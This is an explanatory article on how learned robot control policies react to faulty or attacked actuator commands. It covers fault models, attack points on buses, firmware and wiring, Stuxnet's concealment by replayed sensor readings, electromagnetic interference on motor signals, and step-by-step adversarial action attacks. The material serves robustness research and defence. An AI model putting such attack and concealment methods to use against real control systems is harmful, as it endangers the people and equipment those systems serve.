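# How learned control policies respond to faulty and attacked actuator commands

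## What happens between a policy's command and the motor?

A learned control policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps a robot's sensor measurements to a command for its motors. Engineers train most such policies in simulation, by trial and error, and use them to make legged robots walk, to fly drones and to move robot arms. A chain of software and electronics turns the policy's command into electric current, and the current into force. A worn part, a software error or an intruder can change the command anywhere along that chain. The commanded action, a, which the policy outputs, can therefore differ from the executed action, a', which the actuators carry out. An actuator is any device, usually a motor, that turns a command into force or movement.

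### One control step

Robots act in a loop, and each pass through the loop is called a control step. On a walking robot, the step begins with readings from an inertial measurement unit, which senses rotation and acceleration, and from encoders, which measure the angle of each joint. Because these readings are noisy, a program called a state estimator usually combines them into an estimate of the body's orientation and velocity, as the review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes. The policy receives that estimate.

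*Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists every input to a policy for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. At every step, the policy takes 48 numbers and returns twelve, one per joint. Nine of the inputs describe the body's linear velocity, its angular velocity and the direction of gravity relative to it. Another 24 are joint angles and joint velocities, three are the speeds the user has asked for, and the last twelve are the policy's previous output.

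In most designs those numbers are target angles. A low-level controller compares each target with the measured angle and computes a torque, or turning force. The motor driver, a circuit that powers the motor, then converts the torque into a current. *An Open Torque-Controlled Modular Robot Architecture for Legged Locomotion Research* (2019) gives the conversion for Solo, an open-source quadruped, as 0.225 newton-metres at the joint for each ampere, so 12 amperes produce the maximum of 2.7 newton-metres. The motor moves the leg, and the sensors measure the result.

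The lower stages run much faster than the policy. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026), the policy of a 36.5 kg quadruped runs 50 times a second (50 Hz) and its motor control runs 1,000 times a second, so each policy output covers twenty motor control cycles. The electrical stage responds fast enough that designers can often ignore it. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), on moving policies from simulation to legged robots, reports that the drive follows changes in requested torque up to about 346 Hz. It therefore treats requested and delivered torque as nearly equal at the frequencies where the policy acts, an approximation that holds for a healthy drive receiving the right request.

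A drone goes through the same loop with different parts. In the drone that *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes, an estimator fuses satellite positioning and inertial measurements into a position and a velocity. The policy combines these with the next waypoint and outputs four values: pitch, roll, thrust and a gain that scales the overall speed. Such commands go through further steps before they reach a motor. *Controller Diagrams*, in the documentation for the open-source autopilot PX4, shows the standard chain. The autopilot converts a position error into a desired velocity, then a desired acceleration, then a thrust and a tilt, then a set of rotation rates. Finally, the control allocator divides the work among the motors.

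Designers can choose how much of this chain a learned policy takes over. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022) sorts drone policies by whether they output a velocity, a total thrust and rotation rates, or a separate thrust for each rotor. The module in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) replaces the whole chain and sends a command straight to each motor.

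In robot arms, the servo itself may process the command in several stages. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) compares a servo's factory controller, which runs separate position, velocity and current loops, with a single loop that sets the current directly from the joint angle and speed. Both accept a target angle but convert it into different currents.

### Position commands and torque commands

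Most learned policies output position targets. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review of robot learning, finds only scattered exceptions, including walking policies that output joint torques and manipulation policies that output either a contact force or a target and the stiffness at which to hold it.

A proportional-derivative (PD) loop turns a target angle into a torque:

τ = Kp (θ_target − θ) − Kd ω

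Here θ is the measured joint angle, ω is the joint's velocity, and Kp and Kd are fixed gains. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the second acts like a damper that slows it. The policy usually outputs an offset from a reference angle. In *HumanoidNDM* (2026), for example, a humanoid robot's controller scales the policy's output, adds it to the angle in a reference motion, computes the torque with this formula and clips the result to the hardware limits.

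*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* points out that a position target is in effect a way to command torque, and that the leg never reaches the target during the motion. A gap between target and measured angle is therefore normal on a healthy robot and is not by itself evidence of a fault. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, add that the policy trains in a closed loop with the PD controller, so its learned outputs make sense only with those particular gains.

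A torque policy's output, once scaled, is the torque, with no PD loop acting as a spring in between. A torque policy must also run faster than a position policy. Chen and colleagues ran theirs at 200 Hz, while a position policy on the same robot ran at 50 Hz with a 200 Hz PD loop below it.

Their settings show how differently one error can turn out. Suppose something adds 0.1 to one of the network's raw outputs.

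- In the position policy, a scale factor of 0.25 turns this into a target that is wrong by 0.025 radians, or 1.4 degrees. With Kp at 20, the joint at first receives an extra 0.5 newton-metres. The extra torque fades as the joint moves towards the false target, and what remains is a slightly wrong angle.
- In the torque policy, the scale factor is 10 and the joint receives an extra 1 newton-metre. This does not fade as the joint moves. It goes on accelerating the leg until the policy, 5 milliseconds later at the earliest, puts out something that opposes it.

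The effect of an error depends as much on the gains as on the type of command. The robot in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* has a Kp of 160 at the thigh and calf joints, where the same 0.025 radians would produce 4 newton-metres. The effect also depends on where the error enters. If a false torque of 1 newton-metre enters below the PD loop and Kp is 20, the loop's proportional term balances it after the joint has moved about 0.05 radians.

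*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues for position targets because direct torque commands can make the motion diverge, especially while a leg is in the air and has little inertia to resist them. That does not make position policies safer overall. Chen and colleagues found that their torque policy withstood larger external disturbances than their position policy, although an external push differs from a wrong command. *Tune to Learn* (2026) reports one policy that held a pose stiffly with soft gains and another that yielded to pushes with stiff gains. The gains determine what an error does within one policy step, but the policy's learned reactions matter more over many steps.

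### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, produces most of these policies. At each step t, the robot and its surroundings are in a state s_t, the policy chooses an action a_t, and the simulator returns a reward r_t, a number the designers define. In the A1 experiments, the reward rises as the body's velocity approaches the requested one and falls with high torques, collisions and abrupt changes in output. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over an episode.

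Training adjusts the network so as to raise the return it can expect. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

J = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

E denotes an average over many possible episodes. With γ at 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the future reward to expect after action a in state s. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define it by a recursion:

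Q(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + max_u Q(s_{t+1}, u)

The value of an action is its immediate reward R plus the value of the best action u available in the next state. With discounting, γ multiplies the second term. The Q-function is useful here because the difference Q(s, a) − Q(s, a') is the future reward lost when the motors execute a' once instead of a, provided that everything afterwards goes as it should. This loss is negligible in some states, but in others the same change makes the robot fall.

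### Disturbed actions and disturbed observations

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the action the policy chooses is the action that takes effect. Lee and colleagues drop that assumption and add a perturbation to the action:

a' = a + δ

The action disturbance δ has one component for each component of the command a, and it is zero when there is no fault or attack. The disturbance can depend on the command. For example, a motor that delivers 60% of the commanded value has δ = −0.4a.

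Healthy hardware also deviates slightly from its commands. For example, rotors take time to reach a new speed, so the simulator behind *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) models commanded and current rotor speed separately. A policy trained with such lags and limits has already adapted to them, so their effects are part of its nominal (undisturbed) performance. The symbol δ represents the deviation that a fault or attack adds.

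An observation disturbance alters the policy's input rather than its output. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing policies under disturbance, fixes the order of events within a step. The environment produces the true state, a first disturbance may alter what the policy receives, the policy chooses an action, and a second disturbance may alter that action before it takes effect. The next state and the reward depend on the executed action.

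If a corrupted sensor on a drone that is hovering level reports a tilt of five degrees to the left, the policy responds by commanding a roll to the right, and the motors carry out that command exactly. Under an action disturbance, the sensor correctly reports that the drone is level and the policy commands it to stay level, but the motors receive a command to roll. The next reading accurately shows the resulting tilt, and the policy commands a correction. If the disturbance persists, it changes the correction as well.

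The error therefore appears in the policy's observations at least one step late, 20 milliseconds at 50 Hz, and only through the robot's motion. The A1 policy's 48 inputs include a "last action", but this is the network's previous output, regardless of what the motors did. The network in PX4's *Neural Networks* module receives even less information. Its fifteen inputs cover position error, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity, but not its past commands or any measurement from the motors. One such observation is not enough to distinguish an altered motor command from a gust of wind. A history of commands and movements provides more information, and walking policies almost always receive a short history, partly because of delays in the hardware.

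Researchers have studied the two kinds of disturbance unevenly. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) found learned controllers more robust to disturbed actions than to disturbed observations or altered dynamics. That ranking depends on the size chosen for each kind of disturbance, and it predates the current benchmarks. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested robust training methods under 273 configurations of disturbance, using a library that can disturb actions as well as observations. The robust methods in their structural comparison were designed to handle disturbed observations, altered dynamics or changes in the meaning of a task, but none was designed for disturbed actions. They may still work against disturbed actions, because in the same tests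 a method's intended target was a poor guide to its actual strengths.

### Why checks on the policy can miss the problem

The obvious places to guard a policy are its input, where a check can reject implausible sensor readings, and its output, where a check can reject commands outside set limits. An action disturbance occurs after both. On the drone that Salehi and Pattabiraman describe, each command stays in writable memory from when the policy writes it until the actuator reads it. If an attacker overwrites it there, the policy and its inputs still look normal, and the damage appears only in the drone's movement. An input check may raise an alarm, but only after the drone has gone off course and reached an unusual state.

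Moving the limit check closer to the motor helps only against changes large enough to push a command past the limit. The A1 controller, for example, clamps every torque to between −33 and 33 newton-metres. Adding a false 5 newton-metres still leaves most commands well inside that range, so the clamp does not correct them.

More elaborate filters also don't account for changes made to a command after it leaves them. Muraccioli and colleagues place an optimiser between the policy and the motors to adjust any command that would breach joint position, speed, torque or collision limits. On a real humanoid, it cut violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. But the optimiser finishes its calculation before anything further down can alter the command. The system does estimate unexplained torques from the robot's motion, but the estimate combines the effects of outside contact, errors in delivered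 torque and errors in the robot's model into one signal.

A check at the motor alone can also miss the problem. If an attacker changes a target angle before it reaches the PD loop, the motor driver receives an ordinary torque request and fulfils it, so the measured current matches the request. If a propeller breaks, the motor can spin at exactly the commanded speed while the thrust falls. Detecting either case requires comparing the policy's original command with how the whole robot then moved.

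## How do faults and attacks change motor commands?

A fault is an unintended change in how an actuator behaves, such as a weak motor or a broken wire. An attack is a deliberate change to the command, chosen to cause harm. Both make the executed action a' differ from the commanded action a, and one formula describes many cases of each:

a' = clip(Λa + b)

The diagonal matrix Λ multiplies each actuator's command by that actuator's effectiveness, λ, which is 1 for a healthy actuator and 0 for a dead one. The vector b holds each actuator's bias, which the fault adds regardless of the command. The clip function keeps the result within the actuator's limits, because no motor can exceed its maximum torque.

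### Faults that fit the formula

Control engineers used λ and b long before learned policies became common. *An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) distinguishes a loss of effectiveness, with λ between 0 and 1, from an outage, the complete loss of the actuator. *Appointed-Time Fault-Tolerant Control for Flexible Hypersonic Vehicles with Unmeasurable States* (2025) applies a λ and an unknown constant bias to each of two control inputs on a hypersonic vehicle.

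The table applies the formula to a single motor with a limit of 33 newton-metres, the torque limit of the A1 quadruped.

| Condition | λ | b | Limit | Executed when 10 is commanded | Executed when 30 is commanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 0 | 33 | 10 | 30 |
| Partial loss of effectiveness | 0.6 | 0 | 33 | 6 | 18 |
| Total power loss | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | 1 | 5 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
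| Excess gain | 1.15 | 0 | 33 | 11.5 | 33 |
| Partial loss with bias | 0.3 | −2 | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| Early saturation | 1 | 0 | 13.2 | 10 | 13.2 |

As long as the command stays within the limits, the action disturbance is δ = (Λ − I)a + b, where I is the identity matrix. The disturbance from a partial loss is therefore zero when the command is zero and grows with the command, while a bias adds the same amount regardless of the command. For example, a weak motor may go unnoticed while a robot stands still and become obvious when it jumps.

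Faults often scale a command and shift it by a fixed amount at the same time. *Robust Auto-landing Control of an agile Regional Jet Using Fuzzy Q-learning* (2023) simulates a fault that worsens in three steps in an aircraft's elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down. By the last step, the elevator delivers 30% of the commanded angle minus 0.7 degrees. A command of 5 degrees then produces 0.8 degrees, and the controller has to command about 2.3 degrees to keep the elevator level.

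Effectiveness can also exceed 1. *Nonlinear Fault Tolerant Control of Wind Turbine Pitch Systems* (2026) compares controllers for the mechanism that turns a turbine's blades. It includes one fault that multiplies the control signal by 1.15 and another that adds 0.3 to it. An actuator that responds too strongly can be as troublesome as a weak one, because each correction overshoots.

Researchers model a weak motor in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) multiplies the torque of a quadruped's joint by an efficiency between 0 and 1. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) lowers the maximum torque and leaves smaller commands unchanged. At a setting of 0.4, the first method reduces a command of 10 newton-metres to 4, while the second delivers all 10 because its lowered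 limit is 13.2. The second robot can therefore walk gently without being affected by the fault, and gets too little torque only when a movement demands more than that limit. A result for a motor "at 40%" is hard to interpret without knowing which model the experiment used.

The effect of a fault also depends on whether it changes a torque or a target angle. If λ is 0.6 and multiplies a target of 0.5 radians, the joint moves to 0.3 radians and holds that wrong angle at full strength. If λ multiplies the torque, it has the same effect as cutting both gains of the PD loop by 40%. With a load of 4 newton-metres and a Kp of 20, a healthy joint sags 0.20 radians below its target before the loop supports the load, while the weakened joint sags 0.33 radians. The loop partly compensates for the fault by commanding more torque, but the policy now controls a softer leg than it trained with.

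On a drone, the loss can occur downstream of the motor. In *Fast Fault Detection on a Quadrotor using Onboard Sensors* (2021), researchers ejected a propeller from a real quadrotor in flight. The rotor lost its thrust immediately, but the motor's speed readings stayed valid. The zero in Λ therefore applies to the thrust, not the motor speed. Imitating this failure by lowering the speed command removes the thrust more slowly, because the rotor takes time to spin down. It also makes the fault visible in the speed readings.

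Which actuators fail can matter as much as how badly they fail. *An Active Fault-Tolerant Online Control Allocation Scheme for a Dual-System UAV* (2025) simulates complete failures of a drone's vertical rotors. Failures at symmetric positions affect only the drone's longitudinal motion, while failures at non-symmetric positions also make it roll and turn.

### Faults that need other models

The formula depends only on the current command. Several common faults also depend on earlier commands, on time or on the robot's position.

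A locked joint stays at one angle whatever torque the motor applies. The formula still works if the command is a position and nothing can push the part away from that position. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds a stuck aileron or rudder at a fraction of its maximum deflection. If the maximum is 30 degrees and the fraction is one half, the surface stays at 15 degrees, which the formula expresses exactly with λ = 0 and b = 15.

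For a leg or finger joint, λ = 0 with a constant torque would describe a joint that swings freely under a steady push, which is nearly the opposite of a locked joint. Researchers therefore usually model a lock by restricting the target angle. *FT-WBC* (2026), which studies legged robots that also manipulate objects, keeps the target within 0.05 radians of a centre angle. If the centre is 0.30 radians and the policy outputs 0.80, the target becomes 0.35. This only approximates a lock, because a PD loop still converts the target into torque. With Kp at 20, an outside torque of 4 newton-metres moves the joint by 0.2 radians, whereas a seized gearbox would not move at all.

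A runaway motor keeps driving regardless of the command. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025), on heavy wheeled robots, mixes the command with a fixed value c:

a' = (1 − ε)a + εc

When ε is 0, the actuator is healthy, and when ε is 1, the command no longer reaches it. A motor stuck at full torque has ε = 1 and c = 33. Setting λ = 0 and b = 33 gives the same output, but b then replaces the command instead of offsetting it.

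Other runaways involve feedback, which neither formula includes. Suppose the encoder feeding the PD loop freezes while the target is 0.5 radians away. With Kp at 20 and no velocity reading, the loop applies a constant 10 newton-metres and the joint accelerates past its target. A healthy loop would reduce the torque as the joint approached, so the torque error depends on the joint's true angle, which does not appear in the formula.

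The effect of a delayed or dropped command depends on earlier commands. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, model both faults for a robot hand with 16 motorised joints. In their delay fault, the joint receives the target from a set number of steps earlier. At 50 commands a second, a delay of three steps is 60 milliseconds. If the target is moving at 2 radians a second, the joint receives a value 0.12 radians behind the current target. The delay has no effect when the target is still.

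In this dropout fault, each new target has a fixed probability of being lost, in which case the joint keeps the last target it received. With a probability of 0.2, the joint misses one update in five on average and misses any given three in a row 0.8% of the time. On a torque-controlled robot, holding the last command could be worse than applying no torque, because the old torque keeps accelerating the joint.

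Deng and colleagues also define a "reduced gain", which moves the delivered target only part of the way from its previous value to the requested one at each step. With a gain of 0.5 and a constant request, the target covers 50% of the distance after one step, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. This fault resembles a loss of effectiveness, but the joint eventually reaches the requested position, whereas an actuator with λ = 0.5 never does.

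All six of their faults, which also include bias, restricted range and temporary locking, change the target in software. They point out that these faults approximate errors in the command, not physical actuator failures. This limits what such experiments can show about broken hardware. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the simulated body of a seven-joint arm. The arm's policy takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs how far the gripper should move and turn. Locking the first joint mainly restricts the gripper's horizontal motion, while locking the second mainly restricts its vertical motion. No single entry of Λ corresponds to either fault, because the policy commands the gripper and each joint contributes to several of its movements.

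Jo and colleagues plotted the robot's movements with random noise in the command and with a locked joint, and the two sets looked clearly different. They also tested extra friction. The robot can still reach every position, but a given command produces a different motion. A policy that tolerates altered commands may therefore still fail when a joint locks or friction increases.

### Where an attacker can intervene

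An attacker can produce any of these effects, even if no part has worn out, by changing the command on its way to the motor. The attacker can do this at four main places, which require different kinds of access.

The first is the controller's software. An attacker who can run or alter code there can replace every command the controller sends. The memory attack that Salehi and Pattabiraman assume, described earlier, also happens here. The command then usually travels over a communication bus, a shared digital link between the computer and the motor drives. An attacker who can send or alter messages on the bus can change the command without altering the controller's software.

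Each motor drive also has firmware, the program stored inside it, which may contain the PD gains and torque limits. An attacker with access to the drive could cut both gains to 40% of their proper values, which would have the same effect on torque as λ = 0.4, even though the messages on the bus would still be correct. Finally, electromagnetic interference can distort the signal in the wiring between the drive electronics and the motor without any change to software.

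These places also differ in how well designers can protect them. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, note that cryptography can readily protect digital messages by letting a receiver reject any that did not come from the real controller. They found no equivalent for the analogue part of a connection, where the receiver acts on whatever voltage arrives.

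### Stuxnet

The best-documented attack on motor commands, Stuxnet, took place years before learned control policies were common. Researchers discovered this malicious software in 2010. In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) concluded that its goal was to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from operators. The probable target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges separated uranium by spinning it at high speed.

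Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, an analysis of the code and the plant, describes two attacks, the later of which changed the speed of the centrifuge motors. One run raised the speed by about a third for fifteen minutes. About a month later, another run took fifty minutes to slow the centrifuges almost to a stop and bring them back up to speed. Rotors vibrate as they pass through certain speeds, so each slowdown and restart further risked breaking them. The attack suspended the controller's normal program while it ran, so in the terms used above, ε was 1 and the attacker chose c.

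The earlier attack closed valves so that gas pressure would build up inside the centrifuges. It also recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop. The normal control program kept running on these false inputs, but its outputs no longer had any effect. The security company Symantec found that the code also blocked operators from changing the valve settings during an attack.

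According to Langner, the attack on motor speeds did not replay any readings, although many accounts attribute the replayed readings to it. While the normal program was suspended, nothing updated the stored speed values, so any screen that displayed them would have shown the last values from before the attack. These would have looked right because the speed was normally constant.

Whether Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz is less certain than what its code does. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. They consider Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. Motor speeds written into the code match those of the plant's centrifuges, and Iran's president acknowledged that software had caused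 problems in a limited number of them. However, Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the type of motor drive that the code checks for, and poor manufacturing could also have caused the centrifuges to break.

The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the attackers' software probably arrived on a removable drive, perhaps carried by a staff member who did not know it was there. The attackers also needed detailed knowledge of the plant's layout and equipment. The earlier attack was so specific to these details that small changes at the plant could have made it useless.

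### Interference with the signal to the motor

Electromagnetic attacks require no access to the software. In *Physical-Layer Attacks Against Pulse Width Modulation-Controlled Actuators*, a paper at the 2022 USENIX Security Symposium, Dayanıklı, Sinha and colleagues tested whether interference could alter the electrical signal that sets a motor's angle or speed. They could block every actuator they tested, including servos and ordinary direct-current motors. They could also make servos from two manufacturers follow the researchers' commands.

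The two results correspond to different faults. A blocked motor no longer responds to its controller, much like a motor that has lost power or jammed. A servo under the attacker's control has ε = 1 and a value of c that the attacker can change at will, which ordinary wear would not produce.

*Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dayanikli, 2021), the dissertation behind this work, reports experiments on a fixed-wing drone in flight. Blocking the drone's control surfaces made it crash, and taking control of them let the attacker steer its path. The dissertation also describes a laboratory attack on a serial link, a simple digital connection between electronic parts, which inserted the chosen data with over 98% success. Interference can therefore affect some digital links as well as the final signal to a motor.

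It is less clear how close an attacker must be. The 2022 paper presents a model in which such attacks work at "an appreciable distance". *SoK* (systematisation of knowledge), a more recent survey by Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), reviews over 80 studies of electromagnetic attacks and defences published between 2000 and August 2025. For the two studies of drone servos, it gives a maximum distance of only 15 centimetres. Most attacks of all kinds in the survey still relied on physical access or close proximity. Researchers often assume that stronger equipment would extend the range, but few have tested this.

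Jiang and colleagues also explain that blocking a device is easier than controlling it, because an attacker can disrupt a device with only approximate knowledge of how it works. Controlling it requires detailed knowledge of its internal workings and usually a similar device to practise on. Moving targets such as drones are also harder to reach with a consistent signal.

Little of this research concerns motors. The attacks in the survey mostly target sensors, touchscreens, processors and data links, and the few exceptions include a smart lock's motor and drone servos. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen noticed the same bias towards sensors in 2020, when all publicly known attacks of this kind had taken place in laboratories. The number of published attacks has since grown quickly, but most are still demonstrations by researchers. These show that an attacker can alter a motor signal but give little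 evidence of how often this happens outside a laboratory.

### How attacks differ from faults

Any single altered command could come from a fault or an attack. A motor that delivers 60% of its torque may be worn or may have altered firmware, and the robot moves the same way in both cases. Faults and attacks differ in how they alter commands over time and across actuators.

Faults aren't timed to do the most harm, and experiments usually start them at random moments. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* draws both the faulty joint and the onset time from uniform distributions. Random timing is a simplification, because heavy loads and collisions cause faults, and a fault is especially harmful when the robot is under heavy load. An attacker can choose when to begin. Stuxnet's valve attack, for example, monitored the plant and began only when a specific combination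 of conditions occurred.

Attackers can also coordinate several actuators. Many fault experiments, including those of Deng and colleagues, disturb one joint at a time. Real faults can affect several joints when parts share a cable or a power supply, and *FT-WBC* weakens all three joints of one leg together. But each weakened motor only carries out its command less fully, whereas an attacker can send different motors commands that work against each other. This is much easier with access to software than by interfering with the wiring of one servo. At Natanz, a single controller ran the 164 motors of one group of centrifuges, so changing its program affected all of them at once.

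Physical faults tend to last, although loose connections and dropped messages come and go. *A survey of modularized backstepping control design approaches to nonlinear ODE systems* (2023) describes actuator failures as uncertain in timing and often unrecoverable. Attackers choose how long an attack lasts, and a short one may suit their purpose better. Stuxnet's speed changes lasted under an hour and then stopped for weeks. Langner argues that the aim was to wear the centrifuges out gradually and frustrate the engineers, because destroying many at once would have exposed the cause.

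Attacks differ from faults most clearly in concealment. A fault may be hard to notice, but an attacker can deliberately hide an attack. The replayed readings at Natanz are the most elaborate example. An attacker can also avoid notice by limiting the attack's effects. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that the valve attack may have affected only six of the 18 groups in a module so that the operators would not become suspicious. On a drone, a small constant bias would produce a slow drift that looks like wind.

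Ordinary faults also help hide attacks. Up to a tenth of the centrifuges at Natanz broke in a normal year, so engineers had good reason to blame the machines. Langner points out that staff could still have heard the motors slow down and speed up if they had taken off their ear protection.

### Which attacks have reached a learned controller?

Stuxnet and the electromagnetic experiments attacked conventional control systems, but the published attacks on learned policies took place mostly in simulation. Salehi and Pattabiraman note that this was true of the attacks by Lee and colleagues, for example. In such studies, the researchers assume that the attacker already has the necessary access.

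The tests by Deng and colleagues come closer to a physical attack. They ran a learned policy on a real robot hand and used software to alter the joint targets before they reached the hand. An attacker on the communication bus could do the same, but the researchers meant to imitate faults and did not search for the most harmful changes.

The physical attacks are still relevant to learned policies because they act after the controller has computed its command. A servo responds to a false signal in the same way whether a neural network or a hand-written program produced the real one. However, a learned policy may react very differently from a conventional controller over the following steps, and experiments on conventional systems cannot predict how.

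## How is the most damaging disturbance found?

Random disturbances show how a policy copes with ordinary variation, but they can miss the rare combinations of timing and direction that make a robot fall. Testers who want to know the worst case therefore search for it. They choose a sequence of disturbances δ_0, δ_1, …, δ_T to

minimise E[ R(s_0, a_0 + δ_0) + R(s_1, a_1 + δ_1) + … + R(s_T, a_T + δ_T) ]

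The search must limit the adversary to a disturbance budget, because an adversary free to send any command could make almost any robot fail. A per-step budget limits the size of the disturbance at every step, so that ‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε. A shared budget, B, limits the total disturbance over a period, so the adversary can save it for when it does the most harm. Lee and colleagues suggest that a budget may represent the energy needed to influence an actuator, or how conspicuous the attack may become.

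Budgets from different papers are hard to compare because researchers measure size differently. Some limit the change to each motor's command separately, so an ε of 0.2 lets the adversary change all eight commands of a quadruped by 0.2 at once. Others limit the combined (Euclidean) length of the change, which is 0.57 in the same example.

A search that finds a damaging disturbance proves that the policy's worst case is at least that bad, but a search that finds none does not prove the policy is safe, because it may have missed one. The results can also show which motors are most vulnerable. Some training methods run a similar search to make policies more robust.

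In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks on learned policies, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that most attacks alter observations and relatively few alter actions. An attacker who has the policy's neural network can calculate how each change to an observation affects the network's output. A false command, however, acts directly on the robot, and Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) point out in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* that the equivalent calculation is usually unavailable for a simulator or real robot. Every method below therefore needs another way to estimate the harm a command will do.

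### The myopic attack

Lee and colleagues (2019) estimate future reward from what the policy learned in training. If the policy has a Q-function, they use that as the estimate. Otherwise they use the probability that the policy assigns to each action, assuming that likely actions lead to high rewards. The second estimate is cruder, because an unlikely action need not be harmful.

Their myopic attack has a separate budget, ε, at each control step:

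1. The policy outputs a command.
2. The attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the command would raise the estimated reward fastest.
3. The attacker moves the command some distance in the opposite direction.
4. If the resulting disturbance exceeds ε, the attacker shrinks it to fit.
5. The attacker adds the disturbance to the command, and the motors execute the sum.

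Suppose the policy commands (0.5, 0.2) for two motors and the gradient step gives a disturbance of (−0.6, −0.8), with a Euclidean length of 1. If ε limits the length to 0.5, the attacker halves the disturbance to (−0.3, −0.4), and the motors execute (0.2, −0.2). Lee and colleagues also tried limiting the sum of the absolute changes. With the same ε, this shrinks each component of the original disturbance by 0.45, to (−0.15, −0.35), which concentrates the attack on the more sensitive motor.

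The attack is myopic because each disturbance minimises the future reward expected if the motors execute all later commands correctly. It also disturbs the commands by up to the same amount at every step, even when the robot is in no danger.

### The look-ahead attack

When one disturbance budget covers all time steps, the attacker can choose when to use it. Suppose the attacker has five units of disturbance to use over five steps, and each unit does 6 units of damage at the third step and 1 at any other. Using one unit at each step does 10 units of damage in total, while using all five at the third step does 30.

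To find such moments, the look-ahead attack of Lee and colleagues simulates the next H steps before it acts:

1. The attacker sets up a copy of the policy and its environment in the robot's current state.
2. The copy runs forward for H steps without disturbances. At each step, the attacker calculates a gradient step as in the myopic attack.
3. The attacker shrinks the lengths of these gradient steps until together they fit the budget B. The shrunken lengths are the amounts to spend at each step.
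4. The attacker scales the first disturbance to its share and applies it to the real command.
5. The attacker deducts that amount from B, shortens the window by one step and plans again. When the window ends, a new one begins with a full budget.

Planning again at every step matters because the copy runs undisturbed while the real robot does not, so the two soon drift apart.

The third step can apply either of the two measures of size across time. Suppose the gradient steps have lengths 1, 1, 6, 1 and 1, and B is 5. With one measure, we subtract the same amount from each length and get 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, so the whole budget goes to the third time step and does 30 units of damage. With the Euclidean measure, we multiply every length by the same factor, so the attack acts at every time step. It does about 22 units of damage after replanning, so on this arithmetic concentrating the attack is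 clearly better.

Lee and colleagues report that in their experiments the Euclidean version, which spread the attack over time, usually did more harm than the concentrated version. The example gave the opposite result because it assumes that each added unit of disturbance does the same damage, and that damage at one step is independent of the rest. In the simulations, adding more to a single step eventually had little further effect, and the policy had time to recover from a short burst. The concentrated attack tended to switch off a simulated lander's vertical thruster, for instance, but the policy could sometimes fire it again before the lander hit the ground. Under the spread attack, the lander drifted steadily further from any state it could recover from.

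### What the two attacks did in simulation

The main experiments used Lunar Lander, a simple simulated spacecraft with one command for up-down thrust and one for left-right thrust. Lee and colleagues gave both attacks the same overall budget by setting the myopic attack's per-step limit, ε, to B/H, and they ran ten episodes with each setting. With a B of 3 over five steps, the look-ahead attack lowered the return, while the myopic attack, limited to 0.6 per step, failed. With a B of 5, both attacks lowered the return, but the look-ahead attack lowered it much more. These disturbances are large, since a B of 5 let the myopic attack change the command by 1 at every step, and commands only range from −1 to 1.

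Spreading the same B over ten steps generally made the attacks weaker. Raising B eventually reduced the advantage of looking ahead, because both attacks approached the most harm they could do.

The look-ahead attack also did more harm than the myopic one to a simulated two-legged walker and to three standard simulated robots, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker. Even at the smallest budget, the myopic attack significantly reduced Half-Cheetah's return, but the same budget had little effect on Walker.

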